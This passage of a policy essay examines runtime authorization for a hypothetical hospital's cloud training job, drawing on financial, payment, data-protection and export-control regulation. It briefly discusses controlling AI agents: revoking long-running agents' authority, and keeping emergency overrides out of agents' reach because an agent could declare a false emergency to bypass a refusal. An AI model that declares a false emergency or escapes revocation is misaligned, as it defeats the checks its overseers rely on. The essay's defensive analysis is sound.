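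In a second test, which is more useful to a designer, the researchers added 10 to 20 irrelevant events to each of five cases. A version that treated every change as relevant repeated its decision 74 times and cancelled five permissions unnecessarily. The version that tracked only the relevant facts did neither. For the hospital, this means tying the permission for each scan to that patient's entry rather than to a fingerprint of the whole consent register. But tracking too little is more dangerous than tracking too much, because if the designers leave out a relevant fact, the permission stays valid when it shouldn't.

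### Stopping work that has already started

At 11:30 p.m. the hospital decides to stop the whole job. The scheduler confirms the cancellation, the permission service revokes the job's credential, and the program in Frankfurt exits. These steps don't stop the work in Dublin if the queue there has already accepted a message to process the next batch.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine this problem. They number each period of authority. To revoke one, the system takes these steps:

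1. The central ledger retires the current number, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Every place where the work could have an outside effect installs a fence, which rejects anything that carries the old number.
3. Each provider reports what it accepted before its fence went up and which messages it sent or received.
4. A verifier matches the messages. If Frankfurt sent 12 batches and Dublin accounts for 11, one may still be on its way, and the job isn't closed.

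The verifier returns one of three results: the old authority is finished, it is still active, or the evidence is inconclusive. A long wait alone never changes an inconclusive result to "finished".

If the same machine in Dublin also serves a second study with its own approval, shutting it down would stop lawful research. The scheme therefore lets the machine continue, but only after it explicitly switches to the second study's permission. This prevents it from finishing the first study's work under the second study's approval.

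Zhu and Wang ran 17 scripted scenarios without a real cloud provider, and all ended as specified. In three runs that lacked fences, an operation scheduled before the revocation still took effect after it. In the four runs with fences, including one after a restart, the system rejected the operation. The test is small, but it shows why a confirmed cancellation is poor evidence that work has stopped.

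If a provider can't install a fence, answer questions about its queue or supply a final receipt, the answer remains unsettled unless the provider's permission expires on its own. The hospital should find out whether the provider has these limits before it signs the contract.

### Evidence from several providers

When Frankfurt sends the partly trained model to Vienna, the testers there need evidence about work that they didn't see. Proof of Execution, the scheme of Rhodes and Kang, packages that evidence. A contract states who may do what, and until when. A gateway signs an "allow" or "deny" for each action, and a recorder links the events in a hash chain. A validator then checks five conditions:

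- The work began under a valid contract that nobody had revoked.
- Every action with a lasting effect had an "allow" that covered it.
- Nothing lasting followed a "deny".
- The record is unaltered.
- The declared software versions and inputs match the record.

If all five hold, the system issues a certificate. The gateway blocks forbidden actions as they arise, but the certificate comes after the work it describes, so it is more like a verified log than a permit. The hospital can still require the certificate before the next step, such as sending the model to Vienna.

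Rhodes and Kang also prove a limit on how often a certificate could be wrong:

P(false certificate) ≤ P(broken cryptography) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

Here ε₁ is the chance that an effect escapes the record, ε₂ the chance that the work used an undeclared input, and ε₃ the chance that the recorder's clock ran backwards. If ε₁ is 0.1%, the limit can't be lower than 0.1%, however strong the signatures are. The proof also assumes that the gateway and the recorder can be trusted. In tests on one computer, the validator rejected every record that the researchers had tampered with and every action that bypassed the gateway. The researchers point out that this result follows from the design, so the tests confirm that the program works but not that a real deployment is secure.

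The certificate records what was permitted when each action took place. If the patient withdraws her consent at 11 p.m., the record of Frankfurt's work at 9 p.m. remains valid. The certificate does not show whether anyone may still use the resulting model. For that, Rhodes and Kang use a list of certificates that people should no longer accept, and Vienna has to check that list as well as the signature.

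The scheme is also meant to let someone replay the work from the recorded inputs. Replaying this job would require the scan of the patient who withdrew, which the hospital may have had to delete.

The proof covers only a single logical gateway, which is the most serious limit for the hospital. Rhodes and Kang leave several cooperating gateways to future work, and a job in three cities under two or more operators would probably need them. Collecting one valid certificate from each site isn't enough, because every report can be correct while work is still in progress. Zhu and Wang describe a provider that reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another that reports an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives.

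Overlapping records are a partial remedy. Frankfurt's certificate can contain the fingerprint of the model it sent, and Vienna's the fingerprint of the model it received. If the two differ, someone changed or swapped the file on the way. Errors still add up. If a job makes 50 independent hand-offs and each has correct evidence 99.9% of the time, the chance that all the evidence is correct is about 95% (0.999⁵⁰).

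### When the permission service is unavailable

When a machine can't reach the permission service, the system must either stop the work (fail closed) or let it run unchecked (fail open). A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If a job needs three such services and they fail independently, at least one of them is down for about 26 hours a year. A system that fails closed loses those hours, while one that fails open lets an attacker who can knock a service offline choose when the work runs unchecked.

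The usual compromise is a lease, a permission that lasts for a fixed time without further contact. It lets the job continue through a short outage, but it also lets a job continue after the hospital has revoked its permission. For a job that reads 100 scans a minute:

| Length of lease | Longest outage the job can ride out | Scans it could still read after a revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 seconds | About 8 |
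| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 6,000 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 144,000, counting repeat reads |

The middle column applies only to a lease that the job has just renewed. A job that waits until the last minute to renew a one-hour lease may have seconds left when the service fails. If it renews every ten minutes, it always has at least 50 minutes left. Whether that is enough depends on how long each outage lasts. The job never stops if the 8.8 hours are split into 20 outages of 26 minutes each, but it stops for about eight hours if they come as one long outage.

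*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that the exposure under a timed lease grows with the speed of the work:

exposure = v × T

where v is the number of operations per minute and T is the length of the lease in minutes. If the hospital rents faster machines and the job reads 1,000 scans a minute, a one-hour lease exposes 60,000 reads, not 6,000. The paper proposes limiting the number of operations instead. A lease for 500 reads exposes at most 500, whatever the speed. But a slow job that reads one scan a minute could keep such a lease for more than eight hours, so a combined limit seems best: 500 reads or one hour, whichever comes first.

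He and Yu measured how quickly a revocation takes effect in their prototype, which checks for updates every five seconds. The delay was 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most. At 100 scans a minute, up to about nine scans could run before the revocation takes effect. When the prototype loses contact with the revocation service, it keeps working until its stored information expires and then blocks everything.

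If the broker crashes just after it may have sent an instruction, nobody knows whether the action took place. He and Yu treat the approval as used unless there is evidence that nothing happened, so the agent must apply again. This prevents an action from happening twice but requires some repeated approvals.

The training job can fail closed, with a short lease to avoid needless interruptions. The hospital then loses at most about a day of computing a year.

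### What the checks cost in time

The published delays are mostly small, but they come from very different settings:

| Scheme | What it checked | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Basin and colleagues, first framework | Three web applications | At most 15 ms |
| Basin and colleagues, WebTTC+ | Web applications under six groups of GDPR rules | At most 10 ms |
| Rhodes and Kang | Agent tasks on one computer | About 2.7 ms |
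| He and Yu | Changes to systems on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines | 28.2 ms |
| He and Yu | Changes to systems on AWS | 136.9 ms |
| Das | Nothing yet | Possibly under 100 ms, 10 ms or 1 ms |

In *Enforcing the GDPR*, the original WebTTC+ study, ordinary requests took up to 75 milliseconds in total. Das, by contrast, describes his figures as possibilities that depend on the hardware and where the check is placed, not as guarantees. He writes that anyone who claims such a speed should publish measurements, including the slowest cases and the rate of timeouts.

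The relative slowdown depends on how long the work takes without the checks. Rhodes and Kang's 2.7 milliseconds of overhead made a very short task 66% slower, but a batch of 50 parallel tasks only 4.4% slower.

Most of the saving comes from checking only actions that affect something outside the machine. Das gives the example of an AI model that generates 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) while it plans. These tokens stay on the machine and need no check, but sending a customer's record to another company does need one. At 10 milliseconds per check, checking every token would add 20 seconds, while checking only the message adds 0.01 seconds. Slow work, such as translating legal rules into software or attesting a machine, can happen in advance. The final check then only has to compare the action with its permit and confirm that nothing has changed.

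The sensible places for a check are where scans enter the job, where work moves to another machine, and where a model or an error report goes out. A training job performs too many calculations for any scheme to check each one. The hospital also can't wait until the finished model leaves, because using a scan without consent is already a breach.

Even then, the added time depends on how often the job checks and how long each check takes. If the job goes through 10,000 scans 20 times, a separate 15-millisecond check for each scan adds 150 seconds per pass, or 50 minutes in all. If each check took as long as He and Yu's on AWS, the total would be 7.6 hours. One request per pass, covering the whole list of scans, would cut this to seconds, but revocation would be slower.

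### What wrong refusals cost

Wrong refusals are probably a bigger burden than delay. Suppose a gate handles ten million lawful operations a day and wrongly refuses 0.1% of them, or 10,000. If a person needs five minutes to sort out each refusal, the work takes 833 hours a day, enough to occupy about 104 full-time staff.

A service that is down 0.1% of the time and fails closed blocks as many operations as one that wrongly refuses 0.1% of them, about 3.65 million a year. People notice an outage and fix it because it stops everything at once, but they may get used to wrong refusals that occur steadily.

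If 100 forbidden operations also reach the gate each day and it refuses them all, fewer than 1% of its refusals are correct. Staff who learn that nearly every refusal is a mistake will start to override refusals without checking them, including the correct ones.

Wrong refusals mainly burden people who had no part in choosing the gate's settings. A researcher loses a night of computing, a clerk spends the morning on the telephone, and a patient waits for a result. The organisation that sets the rules is much less affected. It can be fined for a breach but usually not for a wrong refusal, so it has a reason to make the gate too strict. Counting wrong refusals as carefully as breaches and charging review time to the department that owns the rule would both help to correct this.

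### What an emergency override must record

Some refusals need an immediate override. He and Yu keep emergency accounts outside the path that AI agents use, with separate logins, separate approval and an audit. This is sensible, because an agent that could declare an emergency could do so to bypass a refusal.

The log entry for an override should show who used it, under what authority, for which patient or job, and why. It should also show which check the person skipped, what data moved, and when the permission ends. For every human decision, Bhadane and colleagues' controller also records the version of the rules in force and a fingerprint of the record the person saw. A reviewer can use the fingerprint to establish whether a doctor knew of a patient's objection or the screen failed to show it.

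A person's approval can go out of date like any other. Fernandez argues that when a system refers a decision to a human, the answer must also take effect in the same step as the action. If a supervisor approves a transfer on Monday evening and the machine carries it out on Tuesday, the facts may have changed overnight. An override for one patient, for example, should therefore work only once and expire within minutes.

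It must also work when the permission service is down, since that is when people are most likely to need it. The local machine can store the entry in a hash chain and send it to the auditor when the connection returns. Until then, someone who controls the machine could delete the entry, so a printed slip or a message to a colleague's phone is worth having as a second record.

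## Could a regulator write and enforce such a requirement?

The hospital could adopt short leases and logged overrides on its own, but requiring every hospital to do so is a legal problem. Financial regulators have the most experience with such requirements. They have required automatic checks before certain transactions for years, and they still collect records for later review.

### Checks before a stock order

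A broker with access to a US stock exchange sends orders under its own identifier and is legally responsible for them. By 2009, many brokers let customers such as hedge funds use that identifier to send orders straight to the exchange. Traders called this access "naked" when no software checked the orders on the way. Naked access made up 38% of average daily trading volume, by one estimate. Some brokers relied on assurances from customers that the customers had their own controls.

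The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned the practice in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker needs controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit limit, that have an implausible price or size, or that seem to duplicate other orders. The controls must also reject orders for securities that the customer may not trade.

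The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the release that introduced the rule, illustrates why finding the problem afterwards is not enough. Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes:

1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

The SEC moved some checks to the moment before the order, for requirements that a broker can effectively meet only then, such as obeying a halt in trading. Brokers still look for fraud and manipulation afterwards, probably because recognising them often takes a pattern of trades. This is close to Koch's test for runtime checks, which is whether a later review would come too late.

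The release also addresses credit limits that apply across several exchanges. A customer with a $1 million limit may trade on five exchanges whose systems don't share a running total. The broker can then set a limit of $200,000 at each exchange, but can't raise the limit at one to make use of unused credit at another. This keeps the total within $1 million even if the exchanges never communicate. But a customer who wants to place $300,000 of orders on one exchange is refused, even if the $800,000 of credit at the other four is unused. The hospital could divide a lease of 1,000 reads the same way, giving Frankfurt and Dublin 500 each.

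### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, a broker that handled roughly a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the loss happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. The routine had originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, and nobody had tested the routine since.

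On August 1, the eighth server received orders with the switch on and sent smaller orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced about 4 million trades.

Most of Knight's checks came before the orders reached these servers, and the 212 orders passed them because they were genuine. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the servers with those that had entered. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the system that sent orders.

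Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no alarms, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old routine on those too.

Knight broke the rule, and a check in the right place would probably have stopped most of the orders, so the case isn't good evidence that mandatory checks don't work. For the hospital, the right place is the key server. A check when a researcher submits the job would have the same weakness as Knight's, because the scheduler splits and moves the work afterwards.

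The case is better evidence that a legal duty doesn't guarantee a working control. Knight's compliance staff concluded that its controls satisfied the rule after a review that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked. The staff didn't ask what would happen if the servers malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed the yearly certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC found the certificate defective, even though the wording was an accident.

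The other two approaches could have prevented the loss too. According to the SEC, a second technician checking the installation might have found the missed server. Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails about the error, starting 89 minutes before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. That is less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost the firm. Brokers therefore have a strong reason of their own to make these checks work. Hospitals have less reason, because patients suffer much of the harm when their scans leak.

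### A record of every order

The SEC also requires a very large audit log. In 2012 it ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the private body that supervises US brokers, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which records orders across the US markets. A broker's own check covers only the orders that pass through that broker, but someone manipulating a price may use several brokers. The audit trail lets investigators link that person's orders across brokers.

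The consolidated audit trail has been expensive. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), it was not completed until July 2024 and received 154 trillion events that year. In 2016 the SEC estimated that it would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. Savings reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million. A regulator who prefers logs because they seem cheaper than a gate should consider these figures, though a hospital's log would be far smaller.

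### Approving an exact payment

European payment law requires something close to the single-use permit that Das proposes. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a customer who approves an online payment must see the amount and the payee. The approval produces a code that the bank can accept only once, and any change to the amount or payee voids the code.

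The regulation sets the required result but, as the European Banking Authority (EBA) confirms, does not specify a technical solution. A rule about computing would need the same flexibility because signature algorithms can fail.

One payment is easy to tie to a code, but a company may pay thousands of people from a single file, a difficulty raised in a question to the EBA. For such a batch, the code must be specific to the total amount and the listed payees. The hospital could tie one permission to a fingerprint of its list of 10,000 scans. But a single withdrawal of consent would change the list and void the permission for all of them, so the key server would have to issue a new one automatically for the remaining 9,999.

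These financial conditions are easier to check than consent or safety because they depend on numbers and names, which appear in the message itself or in the firm's own accounts and need no interpretation. Financial rules that do need interpretation are also hard to check. For example, brokers told the SEC that duplicate orders are hard to define because a customer may well want to buy the same shares twice. The SEC let each broker set reasonable limits and expected them to be looser for high-speed traders than for private investors.

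A valid code, like an entry in the consent register, doesn't prove that the person made a free choice, because a fraudster can persuade someone to approve a payment of the correct amount to the wrong person.

### What European regulators can order now

Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR require data protection by design and appropriate security. Under both, organisations must consider the state of the art, the cost and the risk, but neither article mentions proof at run time. A regulator could argue that a check before releasing a decryption key is now an appropriate measure for large sets of scans on rented machines. The hospital could reply that encryption, a region lock and a log are enough. Das maps his gate to both articles, but his reading of the law as the inventor does not bind courts or authorities.

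Article 58 is more useful because it lets data protection authorities order an organisation to bring its processing into compliance "in a specified manner and within a specified period". They can also restrict or ban the processing, or suspend transfers to a country outside the EU. After the accident in June, an authority could probably order the hospital to verify each machine's location before releasing the key. The hospital could challenge the order in court as disproportionate, for example if a simple deny rule would achieve the same result.

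The authority can use this power only on a particular organisation's processing. A rule binding every hospital in advance would need legislation. The GDPR leaves room for such legislation, because Article 9 lets member states add conditions for processing health data. Germany already limits where cloud services may handle such data. The GDPR's preamble says these conditions should not hamper the free flow of data within the EU, so a German law that required the same proof in Frankfurt and Dublin would be easier to defend than one that excluded Dublin.

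The AI Act offers a different route through harmonised standards, which are official technical standards. If a provider follows them, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Once the postponed high-risk duties apply, a standard could describe a check that only the approved model version is running, though providers could still comply in another way. A standard can't add duties on consent or data residency that the Act doesn't contain, so those would need an amendment or a separate law.

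### Conditions on an export licence

Licensing gives a regulator more freedom, because someone who needs permission can be asked to accept detailed terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January. It covers exports to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. BIS used to presume that it would refuse such licences. It now considers them case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions, including these:

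- The customer has procedures for screening the people who will use the chips remotely.
- The exporter lists the intended remote users who are in any of eight countries, including China and Russia, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.
- A customer that rents out computing power will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment before it leaves.

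The laboratory test is a mandatory check, but it measures a chip's performance before export. The other conditions rest on certificates, lists and promises. Nobody has to supply evidence when a workload starts, so these rules don't require runtime proof. As Ansari points out, export controls assume that someone can verify how buyers use the chips, but don't provide a way to do it.

BIS could probably go further under the same law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, by making a licence conditional on the data centre refusing any remote job without current evidence about the user. The Act lets BIS issue such rules without asking for public comment. But the condition would apply only to companies that need a licence, and it would not protect the hospital's patients. A general duty on everyone who runs large workloads would almost certainly need a new act of Congress, and even the pending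 Chip Security Act concerns the location of chips rather than the work they do.

### What authorities are asking for

Regulators and governments are mostly choosing supervision and audits. According to Rhodes and Kang, FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 has a new section on generative AI that covers supervision, record-keeping, testing and continuing monitoring for agents that carry out tasks in several steps. Rhodes and Kang argue that their scheme would help firms meet these expectations, but they don't suggest that FINRA requires proof before each action.

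The White House has taken a similar course with the largest AI companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could include a check that blocks unapproved workloads, but the reported terms don't require one. The companies made the underlying commitments voluntarily.

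Executive policy can also disappear quickly. An American executive order of October 2023 required reports on very large training runs and computing clusters, but a new president revoked the order in January 2025. A hospital or cloud company deciding whether to rebuild its systems would have more reason to act on a statute than on an executive order. Ansari treats the order as evidence that governments can administer such reporting, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to evade the requirement.

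### A model rule for the hospital's job

A German law for jobs like the hospital's could read as follows. The numbers are illustrative and would need testing.

1. Trigger: The rule applies when a hospital uses readable scans of more than 500 patients in any 30 days on machines it does not own. Emergency care is exempt and uses logged overrides.
2. Accepted evidence: One key server controls all access to the scans. It releases a key only if the consent register permits research on each scan, a research committee has approved the training program and model for this study, and the machine proves that it has loaded them. It also requires reliable evidence that the machine is in the EEA and a lawyer's signed statement about who can give the operator orders. Any technical method that passes a published test is acceptable.
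3. Freshness: A permission lasts for ten minutes or 1,000 reads, whichever ends first, and all the job's machines share that allowance. The server checks consent at every renewal. Each machine proves its software and location when it joins the job and once an hour after that. The lawyer's statement lasts three months, and clinics register withdrawals of consent within one working day.
4. Failure: If a check fails or can't be completed, the machine gets no key. A machine whose permission has run out deletes its key and stops reading.
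5. Record: The hospital keeps a tamper-evident record of each decision for three years, without patients' names, and sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every night. The regulator receives quarterly counts of approvals, refusals and overrides. It can see individual entries if it gives a written reason.
6. Appeal: Staff learn which condition failed and can have a person review the refusal within one working day. If the regulator orders the hospital to withdraw an approval, the order must give reasons and expires after 30 days unless renewed. The hospital can challenge it in court.
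7. Liability: A passed check is evidence of reasonable care, but only for the facts it covered. Patients keep their right to compensation. Each year, the head of the hospital certifies that the controls work, after an outside test that includes attempts to get around them.

Under this rule, the machine in Virginia would get no key in June. The rule would also limit the damage from a fault like Knight's, because if the scheduler started a thousand copies of the job by mistake, they would still share 1,000 reads.

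Under European payment law, when a customer fails to log in, the bank must not reveal which element was wrong, since that would help a thief. The appeal clause differs because the hospital's staff need to know why a job stopped. The reason should go to them and not to the machine that asked for the key.

### Liability after a passed check

Companies often want a safe harbour, meaning protection from penalties if they have passed the required check. This is reasonable, because a hospital that pays for the checks and is fined anyway may see little benefit in them. However, a complete safe harbour rewards a firm for passing the check even when it knows that the check is missing something. A firm can also wrongly believe that its controls comply, as Knight's staff did.

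Existing law mostly does not give companies complete protection from liability. Under the market access rule, a broker that hands some of its controls to another broker keeps full responsibility. Under the GDPR, an official certification does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for complying. European payment law is also moving toward more liability. According to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026), a new Payment Services Regulation will require payment companies to reimburse some victims of impersonation fraud if the companies' fraud prevention was inadequate. Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* (2026) reported in April that formal adoption was expected that year.

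The model rule protects the hospital only for what the server checked. Suppose the operator in Dublin extracts a chip's signing key and uses it to fake the location of a machine in Virginia. The hospital verified the signature correctly, so it has good evidence against a fine, and the patients can claim against the operator. But if a clinic took three days to register a withdrawal of consent, the passed check would not help the hospital, because the clinic had missed the deadline.

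If the operator has no money, the patients might win their case and receive nothing. Legislators could make the hospital pay first and recover the money from the operator, or require operators to carry insurance.

### Who should run the verifier

Several brokers wanted the exchanges to run the checks, since an exchange could treat all orders alike. The SEC kept the duty with the broker, which must have "direct and exclusive control" of its system, with narrow exceptions. The National Law Review reports that SEC staff guidance lets brokers use independent outside tools. A broker may also hand specific controls to a client that is also a broker, if the client is better placed to apply them and isn't trading for its own account.

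*Governing Through the Cloud* would give cloud companies a larger role, requiring them to keep records, verify what customers do and act against violations. This makes sense for limits on computing because the cloud company can see the whole cluster, but less sense for the scans because the company is one of the parties under suspicion.

The model rule therefore has the hospital run the key server. The hospital also has an interest in finishing its research, so an outsider has to test the server. Similarly, European payment law requires banks that skip the full check for payments they rate as low-risk to have their method audited every year. The auditor must be external in the first year and at least every three years after that.

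### What the state learns and what it can stop

A government that receives the result of every check would learn a great deal about who is computing what. The Consolidated Audit Trail drew a similar objection. Industry groups brought a class action against it on constitutional grounds, and a Texas judge paused the case in July 2025 while the SEC reviewed the system, according to Mondaq's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue*. The SEC has since let the exchanges remove names, addresses and years of birth from the trail, so investigators who need to identify someone still depend on an older system of individual requests.

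On November 20, the SEC (2026) proposed taking direct control of the audit trail, with substantially the same reporting but no personal information. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* adds that the proposal would limit use of the data to authorised staff and regulatory purposes. These limits help, but a later government could change them, and data is safer if the state never receives it. The model rule therefore leaves the detailed record at the hospital, which means the regulator may miss a single suspicious job among thousands of ordinary ones.

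A more serious worry is that a system able to block unlawful work could block any work. Ansari describes a proposed chip with thousands of small security blocks, each holding an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. The chip stops unless it receives a new licence. A design with 10,000 blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a hospital, a newspaper or much of another country's computing by not issuing new ones.

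Supporters can reply that governments can already order data processing to stop under Article 58. But an authority has to issue that order, and the people who receive it can go to court. A licence that expires by default reverses the burden, because the owner must win the case before the chip works again.

The model rule gives the regulator much less power. The rule applies only to the key to one set of scans, so the chips remain usable for everything else, and the regulator has no access to the key server. A hostile regulator could still order the hospital to withdraw an approval and renew the order every month, and the hospital would have to rely on the courts to stop it, as it does now.

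### Small hospitals and foreign evidence

The model rule adds little computing time. If the job reads 10,000 scans 20 times, it needs at least 200 permissions. Even at the 137 milliseconds per check that He and Yu measured on AWS, 200 permissions add about 27 seconds. The larger costs are the lawyer's statement every three months, the yearly test and the staff who keep the register current. These costs are nearly the same for hospitals of any size, so they burden small ones most.

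Payment law reduces a similar burden by exempting small transactions. A bank may skip the full check for online payments of up to €30, as long as the total since the last full check stays within €100 or there have been no more than five such payments. The running count stops a thief from splitting one large payment into many small ones. The model rule's 30-day count works the same way, so a hospital that splits 1,200 patients into three jobs of 400 is still above the threshold of 500.

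Regulators can also avoid requiring the same check twice. The SEC exempts certain brokers that forward orders between exchanges from most of its rule, because those orders have just passed another broker's controls. The exempt brokers must still look for mistaken and duplicate orders. Similarly, a machine that joins the hospital's job in Dublin needs to prove its own software and location, but the research committee doesn't have to approve the study again.

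Several small hospitals could share a key server run by a specialist, with each hospital responsible for its own data. An outage would then stop research at all of them. Some hospitals would probably decide the research wasn't worth the trouble, and a regulator should count those abandoned projects as a drawback of the rule.

A regulator must also decide whose evidence to accept. BIS accepts tests only from laboratories with headquarters in the United States, and it can revoke a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason. A German regulator that copied this approach might reject sound evidence from Dublin. The model rule accepts any method that passes the published test, so an Irish laboratory could certify a location check for German hospitals. This works for evidence from machines because anyone can verify a signature the same way in either country. The lawyer's statement is harder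 to accept across borders because it depends on the law of the country whose orders might apply to the operator.

Common tests also can't resolve a conflict between American orders and European limits on disclosure. Even if each government fully accepted the other's technical evidence, the operator in Dublin still couldn't obey both sets of rules.
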